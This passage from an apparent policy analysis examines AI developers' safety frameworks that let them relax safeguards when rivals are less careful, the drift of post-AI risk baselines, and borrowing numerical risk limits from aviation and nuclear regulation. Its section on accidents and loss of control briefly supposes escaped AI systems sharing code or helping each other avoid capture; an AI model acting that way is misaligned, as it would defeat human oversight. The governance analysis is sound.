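Other industries rarely use competitors as a baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a rival had killed more passengers. They mention research on dangerous viruses as a partial exception, since the added risk from one more laboratory may seem fairly low if several already work with a virus. But those laboratories are strictly regulated, and a second laboratory as likely to leak the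 virus as the first nearly doubles the chance of a leak.

### What the developers' policies allow

In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, reviewed AI developers' safety frameworks. In these documents, a company explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what safeguards it will apply. Thirteen organisations had published one. At least six frameworks referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

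Anthropic had the earliest such clause, and it was very narrow at first. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading for an imminent global catastrophe that AI could help prevent, and only after consulting governments. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. If it did so, it would also have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate AI. Anthropic kept this clause in its May 2025 revision of the policy.

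OpenAI had no such clause in its first framework, published in 2023. It added one in April 2025. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), if the company can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own on three conditions:

- It judges that doing so will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
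- It acknowledges the change publicly.
- It keeps its safeguards stricter than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

OpenAI's safety advisers also consider the risk from other companies' models in ordinary decisions, when they judge whether a model's safeguards are good enough. They use any public evidence of how those companies protect their models. The framework does not apply the three conditions to this step, so a rival's carelessness could influence a decision without any announcement.

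OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 and written to meet Californian and European law, has no clause about competitors. But OpenAI (2026) described the older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach, so that framework's clause about competitors remained in force. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the older framework to Astra, the first model the company had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It linked to the April 2025 update of the framework. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

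Google DeepMind's first framework, in May 2024, did not mention competitors. In February 2025 DeepMind added that it might adopt its own protocols only if others across the field adopted similar ones. It removed that line, its broadest reference to competitors, in September 2025, but still allowed itself weaker security for a model no more capable than publicly available ones with weaker security. The earlier version had a similar provision, which Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* quotes as referring to widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. The September version replaced that condition with the one about weaker security.

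The other three companies are less explicit. Microsoft and Amazon consider how much a model adds to existing tools, which for Microsoft include models anyone can download. Meta set its highest risk level for models that "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning the catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. Read literally, this definition excludes two available models that could each help a terrorist make the same weapon, because the attack could go ahead with the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

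### The case for relaxing safeguards

Suppose two models are equally good at helping people make weapons, but one refuses 99 per cent of dangerous requests and the other refuses half. The developers reason that a determined attacker will use the second model, so raising the first model's refusal rate to 99.9 per cent will prevent few attacks, if any. Google DeepMind made this point when it wrote that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

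Safeguards also require money and time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent. A company that pays for extra protection while its rivals don't may lose customers to them and leave the public no safer. Williams and colleagues think this may be part of the motive, though no company states this in its framework. They add that being strict can benefit a company by improving its reputation with customers and staff and by preparing it for future regulation.

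Hansson's objection about the chemical and the lightning doesn't refute this argument. The developer is choosing between strict and weaker safeguards, and the rival's model will be available either way. If strict safeguards would prevent no additional harm, the developer has a good reason to spend the money on something that would. The case for the clauses therefore depends on whether relaxing safeguards leaves the total risk unchanged.

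To justify weakening its safeguards to match a rival's, a developer must establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would do no further harm. If it were 90 per cent sure of each claim, and the chances of error were independent, it would have about a 73 per cent chance of being right on all three.

Even 90 per cent may be too high. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it still hadn't determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required the safeguards it applied. Outsiders know less about a model than its developer does. A rival may exaggerate its model's abilities in a press release, or keep some safeguards secret so attackers can't study them. Either could lead a developer to relax its own safeguards by mistake, and commercial pressure makes the developer less likely to look for the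 error.

### When misuse would stay the same

For the risk of misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that would have to hold: attackers know about the less protected model, they can switch to it easily, and they gain nothing from using the two models together.

Some attackers won't know that a competitor's less protected model exists, and others won't be able to run it on their own hardware. Suppose that 100 people a year want help making a biological weapon, and that the less protected model would help anyone who asked. If 30 of them don't know about it or can't use it, 70 get help. If a popular developer then relaxes its own safeguards to match, the other 30 can get help too. The number of people who get help rises by more than 40 per cent, even though an equally dangerous model was already available.

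Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold. Two models of similar overall ability usually have different strengths, and an attacker can give each the part of the work it does best. A second model with relaxed safeguards can therefore help an attacker who already has the first.

These conditions can also change after a developer has made its decision. A company that runs a model on its own computers can later withdraw it or improve its safeguards, and the model then no longer justifies the relaxation. It can't do this with an open-weight model, because anybody can download the trained parameters and keep them. The developers' case is therefore strongest when the less protected model is open-weight, well known and easy to run.

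*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same reasoning to developers who release open-weight models. A model that only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and easy to get adds very little risk, so the heaviest testing should go to open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models. This is a sensible way to allocate testing, but *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns against justifying each open-weight release by comparison with the last one. A developer who misjudges a release can't take the model back, and the mistake becomes part of the baseline for the next release.

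### Accidents and loss of control

Accidents don't involve an attacker who chooses between models. Suppose two chatbots have 100 million users each. The less careful one gives dangerous health advice that seriously harms 100 users a year, and the more careful one harms 10. If the more careful company copies its rival's safeguards, the number of users seriously harmed each year rises from 110 to 200. The rival's chatbot endangered only its own users, so the additional harm is new. Williams and colleagues give suicide and "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot seems to feed a user's delusions, as examples of harm that probably grows with the number of people exposed.

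A competitor's weak safeguards are an even poorer excuse when the danger is humans losing control of an AI system. If each of two models has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is 1.99 per cent. That figure would be lower if the models shared a flaw, but it could be higher if escaped systems exchanged code or helped each other avoid capture.

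OpenAI's clause covers every capability the company tracks under the framework, including AI self-improvement, which it tracks partly because rapid progress could make it harder for people to keep control. The clause requires that relaxing safeguards not meaningfully increase overall risk, and this condition should be much harder to meet for self-improvement than for help with a known weapon.

### A baseline that moves

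In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Jide Alaga and Michael Chen distinguish two kinds of baseline. A *pre-AI* baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen found that developers were inconsistent about which they used.

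A company can use both a fixed baseline and a comparison with competitors' models in the same framework. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model before adding safeguards, according to Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include both companies. Each company also had a clause that let it reconsider the safeguards in light of competitors' models. A model could therefore count as dangerous by the standards of 2021 or 2023 and still receive weaker safeguards because a rival had released a similar one.

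With a post-AI baseline, each new model raises the level against which developers judge the next one. Suppose the rule is that a model may raise the risk by up to 10 per cent above the current level. After ten releases, each at the limit, the risk has multiplied by:

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

A yearly risk of 1 per cent would have become 2.6 per cent, although every release met the rule. If the rule had used the original level as its baseline, the second release would already have failed, because it brought the risk to 21 per cent above that level.

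A stricter limit on each release may not help if developers release more often. A developer that cuts each increase from 10 to 5 per cent but makes twenty releases instead of ten still multiplies the risk by about 2.7. Ten companies that each raise the risk by 1 per cent a month will together more than triple it in a year. Stating the limit in absolute terms slows the growth somewhat but still sets no maximum. If each release may add a tenth of a percentage point, ten releases take the risk from 1 to 2 per cent, and later releases can keep raising it.

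The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual growth "risk creep". Ziosi and colleagues add that it may go undetected because developers measure from different baselines. NASA's tolerance of damaged seals grew in a similar way, through the normalisation of deviance, but a single agency held all the records. Each AI company knows much less about other companies' increases in risk than about its own.

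Safety standards can also fall suddenly. Williams and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which one careless developer gives all the others grounds to relax at once. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than its rival offers some protection, because if every company kept that promise, none could let its standards fall below those of the least careful company. But a single company without such a rule can lower its standards, and the others may then lower theirs almost as far.

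### A small addition to an intolerable total

Even a perfectly accurate estimate of marginal risk can be small when the total is enormous. In an online debate about the idea, one participant imagined three developers, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone. Whoever succeeds first decides humanity's fate, and each has only a 10 per cent chance of having made its system safe. The chance of disaster is therefore 90 per cent of the chance that anybody succeeds:

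| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points of risk, because at least one of the other two will almost certainly build the system anyway. The same is true of each developer, so their individual shares add up to only 8.64 points, although the risk would fall by 89.28 points if all three stopped. The shares fall short of the total for the same reason as with the two inventors, who each treated the other's invention as background.

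Williams and colleagues give a legal parallel in which a worker spends time at five companies' asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill even without its mine. Some courts would still hold every company liable, because otherwise no one would be responsible for a death they caused together.

Even the increase in risk of 2.88 percentage points cuts humanity's chance of avoiding disaster by about a fifth, from 13.6 to 10.72 per cent.

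Each additional developer adds a larger share of the total risk when the individual risks are lower. If three developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the third adds nearly a third of the total. But if all three rely on one technique that has a 10 per cent chance of being fatally flawed, the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent with or without the third.

A developer might answer that it controls only its own conduct, and that staying in the race improves the odds because it is more careful than the others. This is a better argument than saying that it adds little to the risk. In the example with three developers, suppose that the third has a 50 per cent chance of making its system safe, the other two still have a 10 per cent chance each, and all three are equally likely to finish first. The chance of disaster is then about 76 per cent, compared with 86.4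 per cent if the careful developer stays out. Joining reduces the risk only if the developer has at least a 19 per cent chance of making its system safe, nearly twice that of its rivals.

But this defence works only if the developer stays well ahead of its rivals on safety. The more it relaxes its safeguards to match theirs, the less good it does by taking part. The developer must also avoid speeding up the race, since more competition could leave everyone less time for safety. And 76 per cent is still an intolerable risk, which the three companies could avoid if they agreed to stop.

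### Fixing the baseline and watching the total

A developer could fix the baseline at a particular year, as OpenAI did for biology with the tools of 2021. This prevents the drift, because the developer has to count all the risk added since then when it assesses each new model. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a permanently fixed standard could handicap a careful company if others went ahead with weaker safeguards, and that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. The second objection is easier to meet, because a developer can revise the baseline to reflect, say, a new vaccine or laboratory technique while still leaving out the effects of AI. The handicap to careful companies is a real drawback, since they are the ones the public would most like to see succeed.

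Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could instead commit to being at least as strict as the industry's current standard, and share enough about their safeguards for others to do the same. Developers would then find it harder to relax their safeguards because of a rumour about a rival. This would not reduce the total risk if the current standard is already too low, and the total could still rise as models became more capable or more companies released them.

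Alaga and Chen recommend that developers say which kind of baseline they use, be more open about the factors that contribute to risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Stating the baseline takes almost no effort and would show readers whether "little added risk" means little compared with 2023 or with last month's release.

Reducing the combined risk is harder because no single company can do it. Williams and colleagues think gradual increases are especially likely to go unnoticed without a regulator or another body that monitors the total. Such a body would need confidential information about every developer's models and safeguards, including any that would rather not cooperate, and the power to act on what it found. In the example with ten releases, a limit of 2 per cent on the total yearly risk would have stopped the eighth, even though that model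 raised the risk by no greater a percentage than each of the seven before it.

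## Setting AI risk thresholds by the standards of other industries

A limit on total risk needs a number, and regulators of aircraft, reactors and chemical plants have set such numbers for decades. In their 2024 paper *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of GovAI considered how AI companies and regulators could learn from these industries. At the time, AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on how much harm, or what chance of it, they would accept.

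Some AI companies had *capability thresholds*, which describe what a model must be able to do before the company adds safeguards. A *risk threshold* limits the risk itself, for example by capping how much a model may raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Capabilities are easier to test than risks. A company can check whether its model gives good advice on growing a virus, but the chance that somebody will use that advice to kill people also depends on how many people want to and how well their targets are protected.

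Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. As an invented example, suppose a regulator will let a model add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack. Analysts estimate that a model able to help only trained biologists would add 1 in 50,000, while one able to guide a novice through the whole process would add 1 in 1,000. The company would set its capability threshold between those two levels of ability, and the more capable model would need safeguards that removed at least nine-tenths of the added risk. Because such estimates are still unreliable, Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to inform these decisions but not settle them.

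### Where the numbers come from

Regulators have three main ways to decide how much risk is acceptable. They can copy the limits of another industry or country, weigh the costs and benefits themselves, or study the risks people already run, as Starr did. Koessler and colleagues found that most seem to have copied others' limits. This may be why so many regulators use the same limit on individual risk, a 1 in a million chance of death a year.

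The regulators' agreement on 1 in a million is weaker evidence for that figure than it looks. It would be a good reason to trust the figure if ten regulators had each reached it by separate reasoning, but if nine of them copied the tenth, it reflects only one judgement, which may have been wrong.

Koessler and colleagues mostly cite aviation and nuclear power, where regulators have long experience with numerical limits. Ziosi and colleagues repeat several of the same figures in 2026, but to show what a limit defined directly in terms of harm looks like, since AI developers usually rely on capabilities instead. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* adds healthcare and chemical manufacturing to the list and concludes that no single industry's method fits every risk.

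Other proposals draw on the law. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) called for a common minimum standard, so that a company with weak thresholds would not pressure others to weaken theirs. They based their misuse benchmark partly on laws in California and New York, which define a catastrophic AI risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Legislators wrote these figures for AI, so using them doesn't require comparing AI to another industry, such as aviation.

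Campaigners for "red lines" want governments to ban certain uses or abilities of AI outright. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the idea draws on arms control, the laws of war and the ethics of absolute prohibitions. An absolute ban is about as strict a standard for comparison as possible, because it allows no acceptable level of risk.

### What the units hide

In aviation, the limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour, which sounds extremely strict. Suppose that a regulator applies it to AI, and that 1,000 independent AI systems run all year, each exactly at the limit. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so together they run for 8.76 million hours:

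8,760,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 0.00876

The yearly chance of at least one catastrophe is about 0.9 per cent. Over a century, if nothing changed, the chance would be about 58 per cent. Both figures assume that each system has only one kind of catastrophic failure. They would be higher if systems had more, because the aviation limit applies separately to every failure condition on an aircraft.

The answer also depends on what counts as a system. A company can run many copies of one AI model at once. If the whole model counts as one system, the limit allows a catastrophe about once in 114,000 years. If each copy counts and a million of them run all year, it allows almost nine catastrophes a year. (The copies would probably share their flaws, which makes independence a poor assumption here.)

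Measuring risk per hour suits aircraft because the danger to passengers ends when the flight does. It suits AI less well because a model may take a few minutes to explain how to make a weapon, and the explanation stays dangerous after the company has switched the model off. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month period might fit the way companies plan, but point out that it would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

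Anyone setting a limit also has to state which accidents it covers. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for flying debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 the FAA replaced them with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, or 100 in a million, for all three together. The total hardly changed, since the old limits added up to 90 in a million, even though the new figure is more than three times each old one. Someone who applied the new figure separately to biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would allow three times the total risk that the FAA does.

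Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million per plant-year. A limit on each plant would let someone who lives beside two plants face twice the risk that the same limit on their total risk would allow. Anyone who uses these figures for AI has to decide whether to apply them to the risk from each model, the risk from each company or the total risk to each person.

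Financial losses are no easier to compare. Anterola and colleagues use one estimate that cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported losses of only $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024. If AI added $1 billion a year, it would raise the worldwide estimate by 0.2 per cent and the FBI total by 6 per cent. Anterola and colleagues also warn that California's $1 billion threshold refers to damage from a single incident, while the $500 billion is a yearly total that includes spending on defence. A model that helped thieves steal $1,000 from each of a million people would cause $1 billion in losses, but no single theft would come near California's threshold.

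### One person's risk and everybody's

If AI exposed everyone on Earth to a 1-in-a-million risk of death each year, it would meet the usual limit on individual risk. With 8 billion people, that comes to 8,000 expected deaths a year.

Two very different dangers can give each person the same annual risk of death, about 1 in a million. In one, AI systems cause scattered accidents that kill about 8,000 people every year. In the other, they have a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everybody, and otherwise kill nobody. A limit on individual risk would permit both or forbid both, even though only the second could end human history.

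Regulators set a separate limit on *societal risk* to deal with accidents that kill many people. IGEM (2015), a standard for British gas engineers, explains that individual risk concerns one person exposed to many events, while societal risk concerns many people exposed to the same event. A criterion for societal risk therefore sets the maximum allowed likelihood of an accident for each number of deaths.

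The Dutch nuclear regulator, for example, limits the yearly chance of an accident that kills 10 × N people to:

1/100,000 ÷ N²

The limit is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths (N = 1) and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths (N = 100). The number of deaths is 100 times higher, but the permitted probability is 10,000 times lower. If the regulator cared only about expected deaths, it would have divided by N instead of N². By squaring N, it treats one accident that kills 1,000 people as worse than a hundred accidents that kill 10 each.

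None of these limits was designed for human extinction, and the result of applying them to it depends heavily on which one is chosen. In the table, the British transport and Swiss limits come from rules for accidents that kill 1,000 people, adjusted to keep expected deaths the same. The Dutch limit comes from the formula with N set to 800 million.

| Borrowed limit | Yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people | Expected deaths a year |
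|---|---|---|
| Aviation, applied to 1,000 systems | 0.9% | 70 million |
| British nuclear, upper limit on individual risk | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Aviation, applied to one system | 1 in 114,000 | 70,000 |
| Usual limit on individual risk | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| British transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 |
| Swiss installations and tunnels | About 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.00000001 |
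| Dutch nuclear formula | About 2 × 10⁻²³ | About 10⁻¹³ |

The loosest limit allows more than 10²⁰ times as much risk as the strictest, and all of them come from respectable regulators. Nobody could show that an AI system met any of the last three because, as with the argument about colliders, the chance of a mistake in the safety case would be far larger than the limit. A regulator who applied those three limits literally would have to forbid advanced AI, whatever the evidence about a particular model, while one who applied the first could approve a technology likely to kill everyone within a century.

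### Strict and lax precedents

A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues found that limits on the yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people range from 1 in a million, for the transport of dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Both countries also set a higher limit, above which the risk is unacceptable, of 1 in 10,000 in Britain and 1 in a billion in Switzerland.

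Suppose that an AI system has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people. That risk is a tenth of the highest that the British standard counts as acceptable, but a hundred times the highest that the Swiss standard allows. The company could therefore correctly say that its system easily meets a government safety standard, and its critics could correctly say that it badly fails one.

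The critics commit the converse sheer size fallacy, which is easy to overlook because a strict standard sounds responsible. The British and Swiss limits may differ partly because the two countries count different things. If the Swiss limit of 1 in a billion applies to each installation, a thousand installations at that limit would together have a 1 in a million chance of disaster, the same as Britain's limit.

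Averaging the standards would not solve the problem, because either side could shift the average by adding more standards it likes. The average could also be wrong, since the regulators may all have been too lax or may have regulated activities that have little in common with AI.

### How to make a fairer comparison

A regulator that wants to limit the yearly chance that AI causes an accident or attack that kills 1,000 people should first write down which industries it will use for comparison, and why, before anybody estimates the risk from a particular AI system. Kent made the same recommendation for colliders. Koessler and colleagues apply it to the limit itself, because a company that already knows its risk has a strong incentive to find that level acceptable. The same reasoning applies to the choice of industries.

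Fixing the limit first instead tempts the company to produce a low estimate of the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest that the regulator could check the company's figures, or require it to use outside assessors and split the question between them. One assessor might estimate the chance that a terrorist obtains a virus, and another the chance that the terrorist releases it successfully. Neither would know how low their estimate had to be to bring the total risk below the limit.

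The list should include standards that are awkward for each side. For accidents killing 1,000 people, it might include the British and Swiss limits as well as the Dutch one, and give a reason for leaving out any obvious candidate. Koessler and colleagues do this fairly well by reporting the whole range of limits, even though that range makes copying a single figure look arbitrary.

The regulator then has to put everything into the same units. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* gives an example from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration considers how likely a device is to malfunction, how likely a malfunction is to hurt the patient, and how many patients are exposed. If 1 device in 1,000 malfunctions and 1 malfunction in 100 hurts somebody, we should expect five injuries among 500,000 patients. With 500 million patients, the two rates would be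 the same, but we should expect 5,000 injuries.

Anterola and colleagues do something similar for AI. They calculate expected harm by multiplying the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm it does. They subtract the harm that would happen without AI, and allow for how the company releases the model. If a model would add $600 million in yearly harm when people use it through the company's own servers, and twice as much when anybody can download it, only the second kind of release would exceed a limit of $1 billion. (These amounts are invented. Anterola and colleagues call their own values illustrative too.)

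Comparing risks in the same units is still unfair if the benefits differ. Shipping regulators have tried to account for this by calculating aviation's revenue per death, using revenue as the measure of benefit. They chose aviation for its good statistics and excellent safety record. If airlines earned $1 billion for every passenger killed, the same standard would allow an AI company with $50 billion in annual revenue to cause 50 deaths a year, or 500 if its revenue grew to $500 billion.

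Koessler and colleagues object that revenue may leave out important benefits of AI, such as scientific discoveries. It can also overstate the benefits, since a company may earn a great deal by taking customers from its rivals. The people a company endangers may also not be the ones who gain. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to weigh AI's benefits directly instead of copying another industry's limit, because those benefits may not resemble any other industry's.

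Comparisons between industries should separately consider whether the people at risk consented to it. Airline passengers choose to fly, but someone who never uses AI can still die in an attack that AI made possible. Some industries already adjust their limits for people who have less protection. American oil and gas facilities, for example, must meet stricter limits where they endanger schools, hospitals and prisons. The closest comparison for AI is probably a limit that protects a hazardous plant's neighbours, since they did not choose the risk either.

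A regulator should also ask whether the people who set each limit would still defend it. Koessler and colleagues mention criticisms of the British rule that risks must be as low as reasonably practicable, but they do not ask this question about the numerical limits they list. The answer can change when regulators revise their standards. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has issued a new edition of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) for consultation. A limit from the previous edition shows what ONR accepted then, and anyone borrowing it should check whether the new edition keeps it.

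Finally, the regulator has to count all the AI systems in use. If it set a total limit of 1 in a billion a year and expected 20 similarly dangerous systems, each could have a risk of about 1 in 20 billion a year. Existing proposals are weakest on this point. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may behave recklessly because they expect their competitors to, but they leave open how a threshold should treat competitors' future systems. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers have not worked out how to combine the different risks from one model. It is unclear, for example, whether a single unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable.

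The regulator in this example might end up with a range and reasons for choosing the stricter or the laxer end, since these steps will not usually produce a single correct number. That would still be an improvement, because a critic could see which comparison the choice depended on and argue about it.

### What governments and companies have adopted

The European Union has gone furthest in requiring companies to say how much risk they accept. Companies can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI). Signatories must define measurable tiers for each of the main large-scale risks, including at least one tier that their model has not reached. They must explain why these tiers keep each risk, and the model's overall risk, acceptable. They must also leave a safety margin in case their tests missed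 something or their safeguards fail, and they may proceed only if they find the risks acceptable.

The Code sets no numerical limit for this decision and names no industry to copy. Companies must define the tiers in terms of what a model can do, although they may add estimates of risk. They must also estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, but a description such as "moderate" is enough. The requirement to consider overall risk improves on judging each danger separately, but it covers only one model at a time. Twenty companies could each find their own model acceptable without anyone adding up the total risk.

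The Code requires a company to report the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Reporting these would improve almost any argument from precedent. For example, if a company compared its model with a nuclear plant on the assumption that only 1,000 people would use the model, the comparison should no longer apply once a million people do.

Companies' own policies are vaguer. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic. All 12 scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

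This assessment also depends on the choice of comparator. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from a framework based on aviation, nuclear power and other mature industries, which three of them had helped to write. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field. But they also report that a company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. This comparison is harder to dismiss because companies would only have to do what at least one AI developer has already promised.

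Stelling, Ziosi, Anterola and their respective colleagues do not report that any developer has adopted another industry's numerical limit on the likelihood of catastrophe. Governments have adopted other kinds of thresholds. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model may pose large-scale risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold is used to identify models that need closer attention, and Koessler and colleagues argue that it should not be used to determine whether a model is safe enough to release. The laws in California and New York use figures of 50 people and $1 billion to define how large a catastrophe must be, but those figures do not limit its probability.

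The evidence may not yet support a numerical limit for every danger. Anterola and colleagues could calculate an illustrative limit for cyberattacks, but found too little evidence to propose one for biological weapons. For AI that automates AI research, they suggested watching for a sudden increase in the rate of progress instead of estimating harm. Admitting that the evidence is insufficient is better than borrowing a figure from aviation.

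But a vague limit is harder to enforce. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though it is still unclear what would count as a violation. If a company promises to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 a year, the state and outside experts have a specific claim to dispute. If it promises only to keep the risk "acceptable", it can later change what that means without revising the framework.
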